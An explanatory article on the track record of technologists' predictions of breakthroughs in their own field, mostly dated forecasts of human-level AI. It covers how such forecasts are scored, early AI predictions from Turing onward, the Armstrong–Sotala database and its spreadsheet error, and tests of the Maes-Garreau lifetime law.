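# The track record of technologists' predictions about breakthroughs in their own field

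## What counts as an insider's forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Journalists, investors and governments often ask the people who build a technology when its breakthrough will come, and the builders often answer with a date. Computer scientists have named years for thinking machines, physicists for fusion power, and carmakers for driverless cars. Many of those years have passed without the breakthrough. The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies now expect machines to match people at most mental work within a few years. Many outside forecasters expect it decades later, and some of them cite the old missed dates as a reason to doubt the new ones.

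In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran a four-month tournament for 169 forecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters, who had been accurate in earlier tournaments, and 2046 among experts. Advanced AI meant a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine. Some participants who expected slower progress argued that past forecasts had predicted AI too early.

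The wide gap is now between the leaders of AI laboratories and almost everyone else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters give a median of 2047 for AI that beats most professionals at nearly all desk work, and experts give 2050. The Institute's earlier *Introducing LEAP* (2025) quotes laboratory leaders, most of whom point to some year between 2026 and 2029. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, compares a similar range of one to four years with a survey of AI researchers, whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

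### Insiders and generalists

An insider is someone who works on a technology or leads an organisation that builds it. A plasma physicist, for example, is an insider on fusion but not on self-driving cars. A laboratory insider is an insider at a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Most AI researchers are not laboratory insiders, and surveys that combine the two groups can mislead. Of the 76 "industry" members on the panel in *Introducing LEAP*, only 20 worked at one of five leading AI companies, and one of those companies, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. The panel's industry members also answered much as its economists did, so the date a chief executive predicts for a breakthrough is a poor guide to what people across the industry believe.

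A generalist has no special stake or training in the field and relies on general forecasting skill, such as a retired civil servant who predicts both elections and vaccine approvals. A superforecaster is a generalist whom organisers have picked for top accuracy in past tournaments. Superforecasters earned that status mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical questions or distant dates.

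Generalists rely heavily on reference classes and base rates. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose a company says its new rocket will fly next year. A generalist might find that six of forty rockets with earlier first-flight announcements flew on time, and start from a base rate of 15 per cent before looking at the new rocket itself.

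Choosing the reference class is harder than doing the arithmetic. One team in the 2022 tournament split over this choice. Some members projected from the language models of the previous year or two, while others used all 75 years of AI, including its many optimistic predictions. Both groups had their facts right but disagreed about which part of the past the future would resemble, and no scoring rule can settle that in advance.

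### Scoring a date

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the date it names. A forecast made in 2020 for 2035 has a horizon of fifteen years. Its signed error is the date the event occurred minus the date forecast:

signed error = actual year − forecast year

A positive signed error means the forecast was too early, and a negative one means it was too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the years in which AI reached various milestones with the years forecasters had expected. AI could write a high-school history essay in 2023, as expected, so the signed error was zero. It gave good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2022, but forecasters had expected this in 2026, so the error was minus four.

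There are also positive errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests as a rule of thumb that what AI company leaders recently claimed would take six months took between six and eighteen months, a signed error of between zero and plus one year.

Subtracting the predicted date from the actual one gives a reliable error only if both dates are well defined, and for human-level AI neither is. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey that gave 2047 for machines better than people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events sound nearly alike, but the survey's dates for them are 69 years apart. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes two scientists who interpreted the same interview question about human-level machines differently. One had in mind a machine that processes information on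 the same principles as a person, and the other a machine that could do about 80 per cent of human jobs.

The word "predict" is also ambiguous. AI Impacts points out that one person may name the year by which an event is more likely than not, and another the year by which it is almost certain. Those years can be far apart. The superforecasters' date of 2060 for advanced AI came with a 90 per cent range of 2035 to 2120. If advanced AI arrived in 2040, their signed error would be minus twenty years, even though the event fell within their range. Someone who names a median date also gives the event a 50 per cent chance of coming later, so a single forecast that turns out too early doesn't by itself show poor judgment.

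Slippage occurs when a forecast date moves later as time passes. If an engineer predicts in 2010 that a machine will work by 2030, and in 2020 that it will work by 2040, the forecast has slipped ten years in a decade. Dates can also move earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

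### Scoring a probability

A careful forecaster gives a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that a robot taxi service opens in a given city by December. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

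Suppose an insider gives each of ten milestones a 90 per cent chance of being reached on time, a generalist gives each 60 per cent, and six are reached on time. The insider scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each success and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each failure, an average of 0.33. The generalist scores 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the insider did worse than the generalist, and worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every milestone 50 per cent. If nine of the ten had been reached on time, the insider would have done better than the generalist, with an average of 0.09 against 0.18.

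Because the error is squared, forecasters can't improve their expected score by raising a probability to sound visionary or lowering it to sound prudent. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*.

Scoring assumes that the forecaster did not already know the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast past events using web pages that search engines were supposed to have filtered by date. When the pages contained later information, the model's Brier score was 0.10. Without it, the score was 0.24, barely better than answering 50 per cent every time. Later knowledge can also distort people's memories, so a dated, written forecast is better evidence than a recollection of having predicted something.

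Few forecasts about human-level AI itself can be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without outcomes, nobody can check whether the things that a forecaster rates at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Scorers have to use nearer milestones and hope that skill at predicting those is some guide to skill at predicting human-level AI.

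### Forecasts, targets and promises

A forecast states what the speaker believes will happen. Many statements treated as insiders' forecasts don't do this. Some are targets, which are dates that an organisation works towards. A manager may sensibly choose a target that the team has only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because it makes people hurry, so a missed target is weak evidence of what the manager believed.

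Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. These are forecasts, though Altman gave no probability for either. They are also targets, because he called the two objectives the core thrust of the company's research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first. This counts as a hit, but OpenAI set the goal, put its own staff and computers behind it, and then judged the result.

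A sales promise is a date that someone gives customers or investors to get their money. For example, a carmaker may take payment today for a feature due next year. The speaker gains as soon as the buyer believes the date, whether or not the feature arrives. The date may still be sincere, but outsiders often can't tell. The practical approach is to record who the audience was and what the speaker stood to gain, and to give more weight to dates the same person gave when they weren't selling anything.

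A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met, such as a level of funding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a group of AI forecasters expects an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments impose a pause before then and no such system arrives in 2027, the forecast will be void rather than wrong. The forecaster must state the condition in advance. A technologist who says only after the deadline that the budget was too small may have a good excuse, but did not make a conditional forecast.

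Conditions get lost in retelling. The medians of 2047 and 2050 from the Institute's 2026 survey are the years people expect *if* such AI arrives before 2100, an outcome that the median expert put at 80 per cent. Put the condition back and the expert date moves. Half of 80 per cent is only a 40 per cent chance by 2050. By 2065, the year by which experts saw a 75 per cent chance on the same condition, the figure is 60 per cent. The point of even odds therefore lies somewhere between the two, later than the headline year. (This is rough, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.)

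### Why the misses come in first

Suppose a hundred forecasters name dates spread evenly over the next hundred years, and the event comes in year 50. In year 20, a scorer can grade only the twenty forecasts whose dates have passed, and all twenty were too early. Results published then would make the forecasters look far too optimistic, even though the group's median is exactly right. Once the event happens, the scorer can grade every forecast. Half the dates are too early and half too late, and the average signed error is zero.

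Only forecasts whose dates have passed can be scored, and statisticians call the resulting distortion censoring. It is most severe for a technology that has not arrived, because every predicted date that has passed is necessarily a miss. A list of missed dates for fusion power or human-level AI, however long, therefore cannot alone show that the forecasters were biased, since unbiased forecasters would produce one too.

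Milder forms of this occur in any running tally. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) showed one hit among five settled predictions, a success rate of 20 per cent. It did not count six predictions that were still open. Once those are settled, the rate for all eleven could be anywhere from 9 to 64 per cent.

### What could show bias

Repeated slippage is better evidence than a missed date because it follows the same people, or the same field, through several attempts. It still needs careful interpretation, because AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* observes that some reasonable views about the date of AI look the same after time has passed. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 2.3 per cent chance of coming in any given year will, without bias, always put the median about thirty years ahead until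 it happens. On that view, the chance of no breakthrough is about one in two after thirty years, one in four after sixty, and one in eight after ninety. If a field's forecasters have put success thirty years away for ninety years, they have been either unlucky or wrong. The shorter the horizon they keep renewing, the sooner bad luck becomes an implausible explanation.

A second test is the share of all forecasts that have failed, counting those whose dates lie ahead in the total. In the invented case above, 20 of the 100 forecasts had failed by year 20. If the same hundred people had crowded their dates into the first 25 years, 80 would have failed by then. A list of failures would look much the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a count of all the forecasts. That count is hard to get because the news covers bold forecasts of near dates but seldom reports "not in my lifetime".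 AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates, very roughly, that public statements about human-level AI give dates less than a decade earlier than survey answers do. It also warns collectors against recording opinions that AI will come before some date while leaving out opinions that it will come after.

The remaining test is a comparison with technologies that did arrive, because forecasts that gave too late a date can be scored for those as well. Some were late by decades. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would make the signed error about minus 28 years.

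Counting only the breakthroughs that have already happened also distorts the record, because a forecast whose date hasn't arrived can be proved too cautious but not too optimistic. For example, the table in Asterisk includes an AI-written novel that becomes a *New York Times* best-seller, which forecasters expected in 2046. If an AI writes one in 2030, the forecast will be scored as sixteen years too late, but nobody can score it as too early until 2046.

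The cleanest remedy is to score every forecast in a batch after all the deadlines have passed. The annual State of AI Report comes close. It publishes predictions for the following twelve months and grades them publicly a year later. It has made 78 since 2018, of which 69 have been graded and nine are still open. However, a good record at twelve months is weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts twenty years out.

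## Dated predictions of human-level AI, 1950 to 2012

The best-known early date for a thinking machine comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. This is a much lower bar than human-level AI, because the machine would only have to fool interrogators in three games out of ten, and even random guesses would be wrong in five. By 2000 nobody had built such a program.

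Turing called his date a conjecture, but he also gave a calculation, which few early forecasters did. He thought the game would need at most about a billion digits of storage, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his pace for fifty years would produce roughly a billion digits, if none of it "went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child.

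Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, set much nearer dates. They made four predictions for the next ten years in a joint lecture, which Simon delivered to operations researchers in November 1957 and which was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that computers would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. Their fourth prediction, quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's chapter on Simon, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after the predicted deadline.

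None of Simon's four predictions was about human-level AI. About that, he said only that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future," without naming a year. Later readers tend not to separate that claim from the four predictions. For example, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judges the whole lecture against a horizon of about ten years. When a professor asked Simon about the chess prediction four decades later, he replied in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998) that the four predictions had nothing to do with Turing's test, and advised the professor to read the entire article.

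Simon came closer to dating human-level AI in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This is only a partial defence, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do every job better. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do still covers all work, and no such machines existed by 1980.

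Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, gave vaguer dates. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he said that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation has no exact length, but by most definitions that one ended in the 1990s.

Critics often quote a prediction that Minsky may never have made. In 1970 Brad Darrach, a reporter for *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also points out clear errors in the article, which called Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a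 straight corridor as fit to explore the moon alone. Minsky later recalled that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that success might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could find no record of McCarthy saying this before 1977, so it remains uncertain whether Minsky made the 1970 prediction.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. If the last two forecasts describe the same event, his date moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970. Still,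 his 1959 and 1970 ranges overlap, so he was more consistent than his central dates suggest.

Researchers largely stopped giving dates after the early 1970s, and for about two decades after the field's first disappointments they published hardly any. Muehlhauser reports that a search of the literature found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three were made by extrapolating the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow task. So AI researchers did not spend every decade promising human-level machines in twenty years.

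### A database of 95 dates

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers had gathered these from the literature since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong and Sotala defined as a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance".

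Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down; the year by which a predictor put the chance at 50 per cent; and the median respondent's answer in a survey. He did not adjust predictions that dated only partial or superhuman AI, because the collection held about as many of one as of the other. Loose phrases required judgment. "Within thirty years", for instance, becomes fifteen years if read as a range and thirty if read as a deadline.

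This makes very different statements comparable, but it loses the forecasters' uncertainty. Good's forecast of 1994, give or take ten years, counts the same as a prediction of 1994 with no range.

The resulting dates often differed by fifty years, and seven predictors named years after 2100. Of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 per cent) they classed as non-expert. The expert and non-expert distributions looked almost identical to each other and to that of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not help in predicting when AI would arrive, and that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as those who had already failed. They also found that the data did not support the idea that people expect AI to arrive towards the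 end of their own lives.

A common explanation for the popularity of twenty years is that the date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to refute during the researcher's career. But the clustering alone is modest evidence of bias, and Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference. An unbiased forecaster who sees the same small chance of AI every year can also keep naming a date twenty years ahead. On that view, the chance of no human-level AI between 1950 and 2012 was about 12 per cent, which is low but not implausible.

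The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker still. The 15 failures were among the 95 predictions in the collection, so Armstrong and Sotala were partly comparing the collection with itself. A twenty-year forecast could have failed by 2012 only if it dated from before 1992, and few people published dates between 1972 and 1992. Most of the failures therefore come from the field's first years.

### The misread column

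The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data had no column separating experts from non-experts. It had eight columns recording how each person arrived at a date, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority".

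She then found that 62 predictions carried the label "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts, and that the remaining 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Kaj Sotala suggested that this was indeed what had happened, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on a mistake.

As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" meant either that an expert had offered an intuition without further argument, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts said. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was therefore in the non-expert group because he had justified his date with a model. Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was in the expert group because he had quoted AI researchers. Five people, including Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another.

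These duplicates make up only a little over 10 per cent of the data, so they can't explain the whole resemblance. The label also had some relation to expertise. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, though she thought another thirty doubtful for other reasons. She concluded that the grouping is too muddled to support any claim about experts. In her view, Armstrong and Sotala had really found that dates resting on expert authority look much like dates resting on anything else. This didn't surprise her, since whether a person mentions reasons on a given day is close to random.

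The finding that experts match non-experts is therefore unsupported, but Grace did not prove that the two groups differ, because she had no time to reclassify all the predictors. She did have an edited version of the same data that divided predictors by occupation, and Armstrong used this division to recalculate the horizons. The division separates researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who try to build a single system with the full range of human abilities, from other AI researchers, most of whom work on narrower problems.

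| Group | Horizon of 10 to 25 years | Horizon over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers predicted that AGI was 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers did, and in this they were closer to futurists. People who think AGI is near may be more likely to go into AGI research, which would produce this gap without anyone exaggerating. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away hardly fits the other AI researchers, since almost as many of them expected to wait more than 75 years as expected to wait 10 to 25.

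Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured horizons of 10 to 25 years over other dates, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". That window is wider than the 16 to 25 years used in the original analysis, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. The preference for a date about two decades away is weaker but remains, mainly among AGI researchers and futurists.

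The finding that forecasters disagree widely also holds, because it did not depend on the faulty column. If one AI researcher says 2020 and another says 2070, at least one is badly wrong, whatever their qualifications. The argument from feedback holds too. Armstrong and Sotala cited psychological research showing that experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, which few people who predict a date for human-level AI do. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the conclusion that expert judgment on AI dates is poor, two years before the correction. The disagreement and the lack of feedback can still support that conclusion, but nobody can use the 2012 data to argue that an expert's date is worth no more than a non-expert's.

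The collection also relies heavily on a few sources, which no regrouping can fix. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals in the edited data and found that about 70 per cent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews had appeared on a website that the Singularity Institute created. Muehlhauser suspected that a search by people in other circles, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

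### What researchers said when someone asked

Apart from Kruel's interviewees, most people in the database had volunteered their dates. A 1972 poll gives some idea of what the rest of the field thought. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Of these, 63 answered a question about how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at an adult human level. According to Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, nobody chose five years, one chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty and 26 chose more than fifty.

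The poll's median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Only two years before the poll, Good had predicted 1994. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, it would be eight years later than the poll's median and fifty years later than Simon predicted in 1960.

These 63 people deserve more weight in the history than they usually get. Grace points out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that the Singularity Institute's collection has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The early field's reputation for wild optimism is based largely on those eleven. Armstrong's rule for surveys makes the imbalance worse because it reduces a poll of any size to one median date, which counts the same as one person's guess.

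AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear who ran the poll, and Michie described little of the method. The choices were coarse, so a respondent who expected to wait thirty-five years had to pick twenty or fifty. Sotala tried to allow for this by sorting the database's dates into the same five categories, and the polled researchers' predictions were still clearly later. The field had had several disappointments by 1972, so part of the contrast with Simon and Minsky may reflect a change of mood over the previous decade. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for such forecasts and that he could only record samples of opinion.

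Researchers in 1972 may also have had reasons to sound cautious. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study, describes a meeting in Italy that June where ten men from AI and related industries, including Michie, discussed the dangers of machine intelligence. They said it was too early to speculate about the social effects of their work. The study treats this as disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. These ten were not the poll's respondents, but the episode suggests that insiders can also have reasons to predict a distant date.

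Even so, volunteers can be expected to name earlier dates than people who answer a poll, because someone who thinks a breakthrough is a century away has little to announce. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications say nothing about how soon human-level AI might come, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less motive to write. The mathematician Richard Bellman made fun of this in a 1958 reply to Simon and Newell, advising anyone who wanted honour as a prophet to "never make negative predictions" (reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, 2019).

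Sceptics who did speak often gave no date, so they are missing from a database of dates. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer could eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Neither Shannon nor Pierce can appear in the database, though a poll with a box for "more than fifty years" would have counted both.

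So a reader in 1972 who followed only the published dates would have learned what the optimists thought, but not what most of the field thought. It is uncertain how much their views differed. Good's 1970 prediction was 24 years ahead, about half the poll's median, but that is only one person's prediction. For later predictions, AI Impacts put the gap between public statements and survey answers at less than a decade.

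### Work and insight

Some forecasters gave arguments for their dates, and Armstrong and Sotala asked which arguments could justify a date. They distinguished progress that comes from accumulated work, which they called "grind", from progress that needs a new idea.

People can forecast progress fairly well when it comes from accumulated work. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly late, even though making one takes a good deal of creativity. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily for decades because that growth averaged the efforts of thousands of engineers. Project managers are often good at estimating how long a job will take, but they do worse on projects they are directly involved in.

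Turing's estimate of sixty programmers and Moravec's extrapolations of computer power were forecasts of this kind. Such forecasts hold only if the task needs more work but no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many forecasters who expected AI once computers matched the brain's power never showed that this power would be enough. They found the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it in detail the most convincing, because it mostly requires better versions of known tools. McCarthy thought that AI needed ideas more than labour. In 1977 he said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and put the wait at anywhere from five to five hundred years.

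Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to show how hard it is to predict when an insight will come. Mathematicians seldom predict when such problems will be solved. They took the conjecture's age as a hint that a solution was probably not close, but thought any predicted date would need very wide error bars. They added that AI might be even harder to predict, because nobody knew which insights it was missing, while it is clear what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to establish.

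The proof came fourteen years later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found it with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. The problem's age had been a poor guide to when it would be solved. A forecaster in 2012 who gave a problem unsolved for 153 years an even chance of lasting another 153 would have predicted a median date of 2165, a signed error of minus 139 years.

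The proof also makes work and insight harder to separate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Some of the insight came from a machine that engineers had improved largely by adding computing power and data. If work can produce insights like this, a forecaster who follows the work might be able to predict when the insights will come. So far there is little sign that forecasters can do this. In December 2024, when the growth in computing power was plain to everyone in the field, the median AI researcher in the survey that Todd cites still did not expect AI to solve a problem of this rank until about 2054.

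## Whether forecasters place the breakthrough within their own lifetimes

A popular explanation for early forecast dates is that technologists want to be alive for the breakthrough. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this idea the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the journalist Joel Garreau. If the law is right, a forecast date depends partly on the forecaster's year of birth. That has no bearing on when a technology will arrive, so outsiders have good reason to discount the forecast.

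### From a talk to a law

Maes presented the idea in June 1993 at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, Austria. The festival's programme, *Genetic Art • Artificial Life* (1993), lists her on a panel called "The Desire for Immortality". Another panellist, Larry Yaeger of Apple, says in a statement next to the listing that he took up artificial life because he hoped to copy his mind onto a computer just before he died.

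Nobody can now check what Maes found. Kelly reports that she did not write up the talk or keep the data, and her text on the festival's website, *Building Artificial Creatures* (1993), is about software animals. The main account comes from Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who attended the festival and described her talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage. According to Brooks, Maes looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their consciousness into silicon. She plotted each person's predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case.

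Brooks does not say there how many people this involved. A perfect match among a few people could also come from a shared forecast. If six enthusiasts born around 1950 had all read the same projection of computer power and said 2020, each would have predicted that uploading would arrive when they were about seventy, without considering their own death.

Some of Maes's colleagues expected that a machine more intelligent than any person would develop mind uploading almost at once, and that anyone who lived to see the machine could therefore live forever. They called its arrival the Singularity. For his post *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly gathered, with a researcher's help, all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, along with the predictors' birth dates. Half of the predictions placed the Singularity before the predictor's death, assuming the predictor lived to 100.

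From this, Kelly proposed that "most favorable predictions about future technology" fall within the predictor's lifetime. His data do not support this, because only half of the predictions did so, even assuming that predictors live to 100, which few people do. Kelly also admitted that he had not checked many predictions about other technologies.

The law's name is now used for two claims. The weaker one, which Kelly's law actually states, is that most predicted dates fall sometime before the forecaster's expected death. The stronger one is that the dates cluster near that death, as Maes reportedly found. Later writers confuse the two. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Kelly for the stronger claim.

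### Do dates cluster near death?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strong version of the law on the Singularity Institute's collection of predicted dates for human-level AI. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 (22 per cent) put AI within five years either side of the predictor's expected death, and Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law.

Whether 22 per cent is low depends on how many matches chance alone would produce. Suppose forecasters have between 20 and 45 years left to live, and choose horizons spread evenly from 0 to 50 years with no thought of death. A window of five years either side of death is ten years wide and always lies within those fifty years:

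chance of a match = 10 ÷ 50 = 20%

That comes to 11 matches in 55, one fewer than Armstrong and Sotala found. Actual predictions cluster around twenty years ahead, but this makes little difference. If everyone said "twenty years", only forecasters with 20 to 25 years left to live would match, and they too make up a fifth of a group whose remaining years are spread evenly from 20 to 45. A few predicted dates more than a century away would slightly lower the number of matches.

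The result rules out many forecasters having matched their predicted date to their own death, though a few may have. If half had done so and the rest had ignored their own death, about 33 of the 55 predictions would fall in the window. If only one in ten had done so, the expected number would be about 15, and a sample this small could easily show 12.

The test also depends on how long forecasters expect to live. Maes used the age of 70. Kaj Sotala had earlier assumed that people would live to 80 and counted predictions that fell within five years of that age, so a forecaster who dated AI to his own 70th birthday would have missed the window by five years. Sotala's calculation covered 37 people with one prediction each, and Stuart Armstrong reports in *AI timeline predictions* (2012) that six of the predictions (16 per cent) fell within the window. Moving the window to age 70 raises the count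 to eight (22 per cent), again about what chance would give.

If people predicted that AI would arrive around the time of their own deaths, each extra year of age would shorten the forecast horizon by about a year, and age and horizon would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is almost none, though some other influence could be masking a weak effect. AI Impacts used a later version of Armstrong and Sotala's database, so its result does not independently confirm theirs.

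### Dates at any time before death

Even if the weak version were true, one could infer almost nothing from it about forecasters' motives. A 40-year-old who says "twenty years" expects to see the breakthrough at 60, whether she is afraid of dying, has extrapolated a trend or has picked a round number. With a life expectancy of 80, everyone under 60 who gives that answer fits the law. The invented forecasters in the calculation above ignore death, yet 65 per cent of their dates would fall within their lifetimes, because they have an average of 32.5 years left and choose dates from a 50-year range.

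Sotala's data don't support Kelly's claim that most predictions place the breakthrough within the predictor's lifetime. Sotala checked 65 predictions against a life expectancy of 80 and found that 31 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 fell within it. His method is slightly biased against Kelly's claim, because when he didn't know a predictor's age, he included the prediction only if its date was so distant that the predictor would obviously be dead.

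Whether a person fits the law can also depend on the assumed lifespan. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly gives Ray Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as about 2040. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be about 92 then. He fits the law if predictors live to 100, as Kelly assumed, but not if they live to 80.

When people expect a breakthrough very soon, nearly all of them are placing it within their own lifetimes. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which US adults gave a median of five years for human-level AI, excluding those who said it would never come. A 70-year-old and a 20-year-old who give that answer can both expect to see it.

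The laboratory leaders who name years between 2026 and 2029 also place the breakthrough within their own lifetimes, because those years are close. A generalist who wants to discount their predictions needs a reason other than the forecasters' expecting to live to see the breakthrough.

### Age in recent surveys

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of more than 900 members of the Swedish public, found that older people expected some developments sooner. For superintelligent machines beyond human control, the correlation between age and predicted time was −0.19. The strong version of the lifetime hypothesis predicts a negative correlation, but this one is small, and age accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how people's predictions ranked. For AI that performs every job as well as people do, the correlation was −0.12 and not statistically significant.

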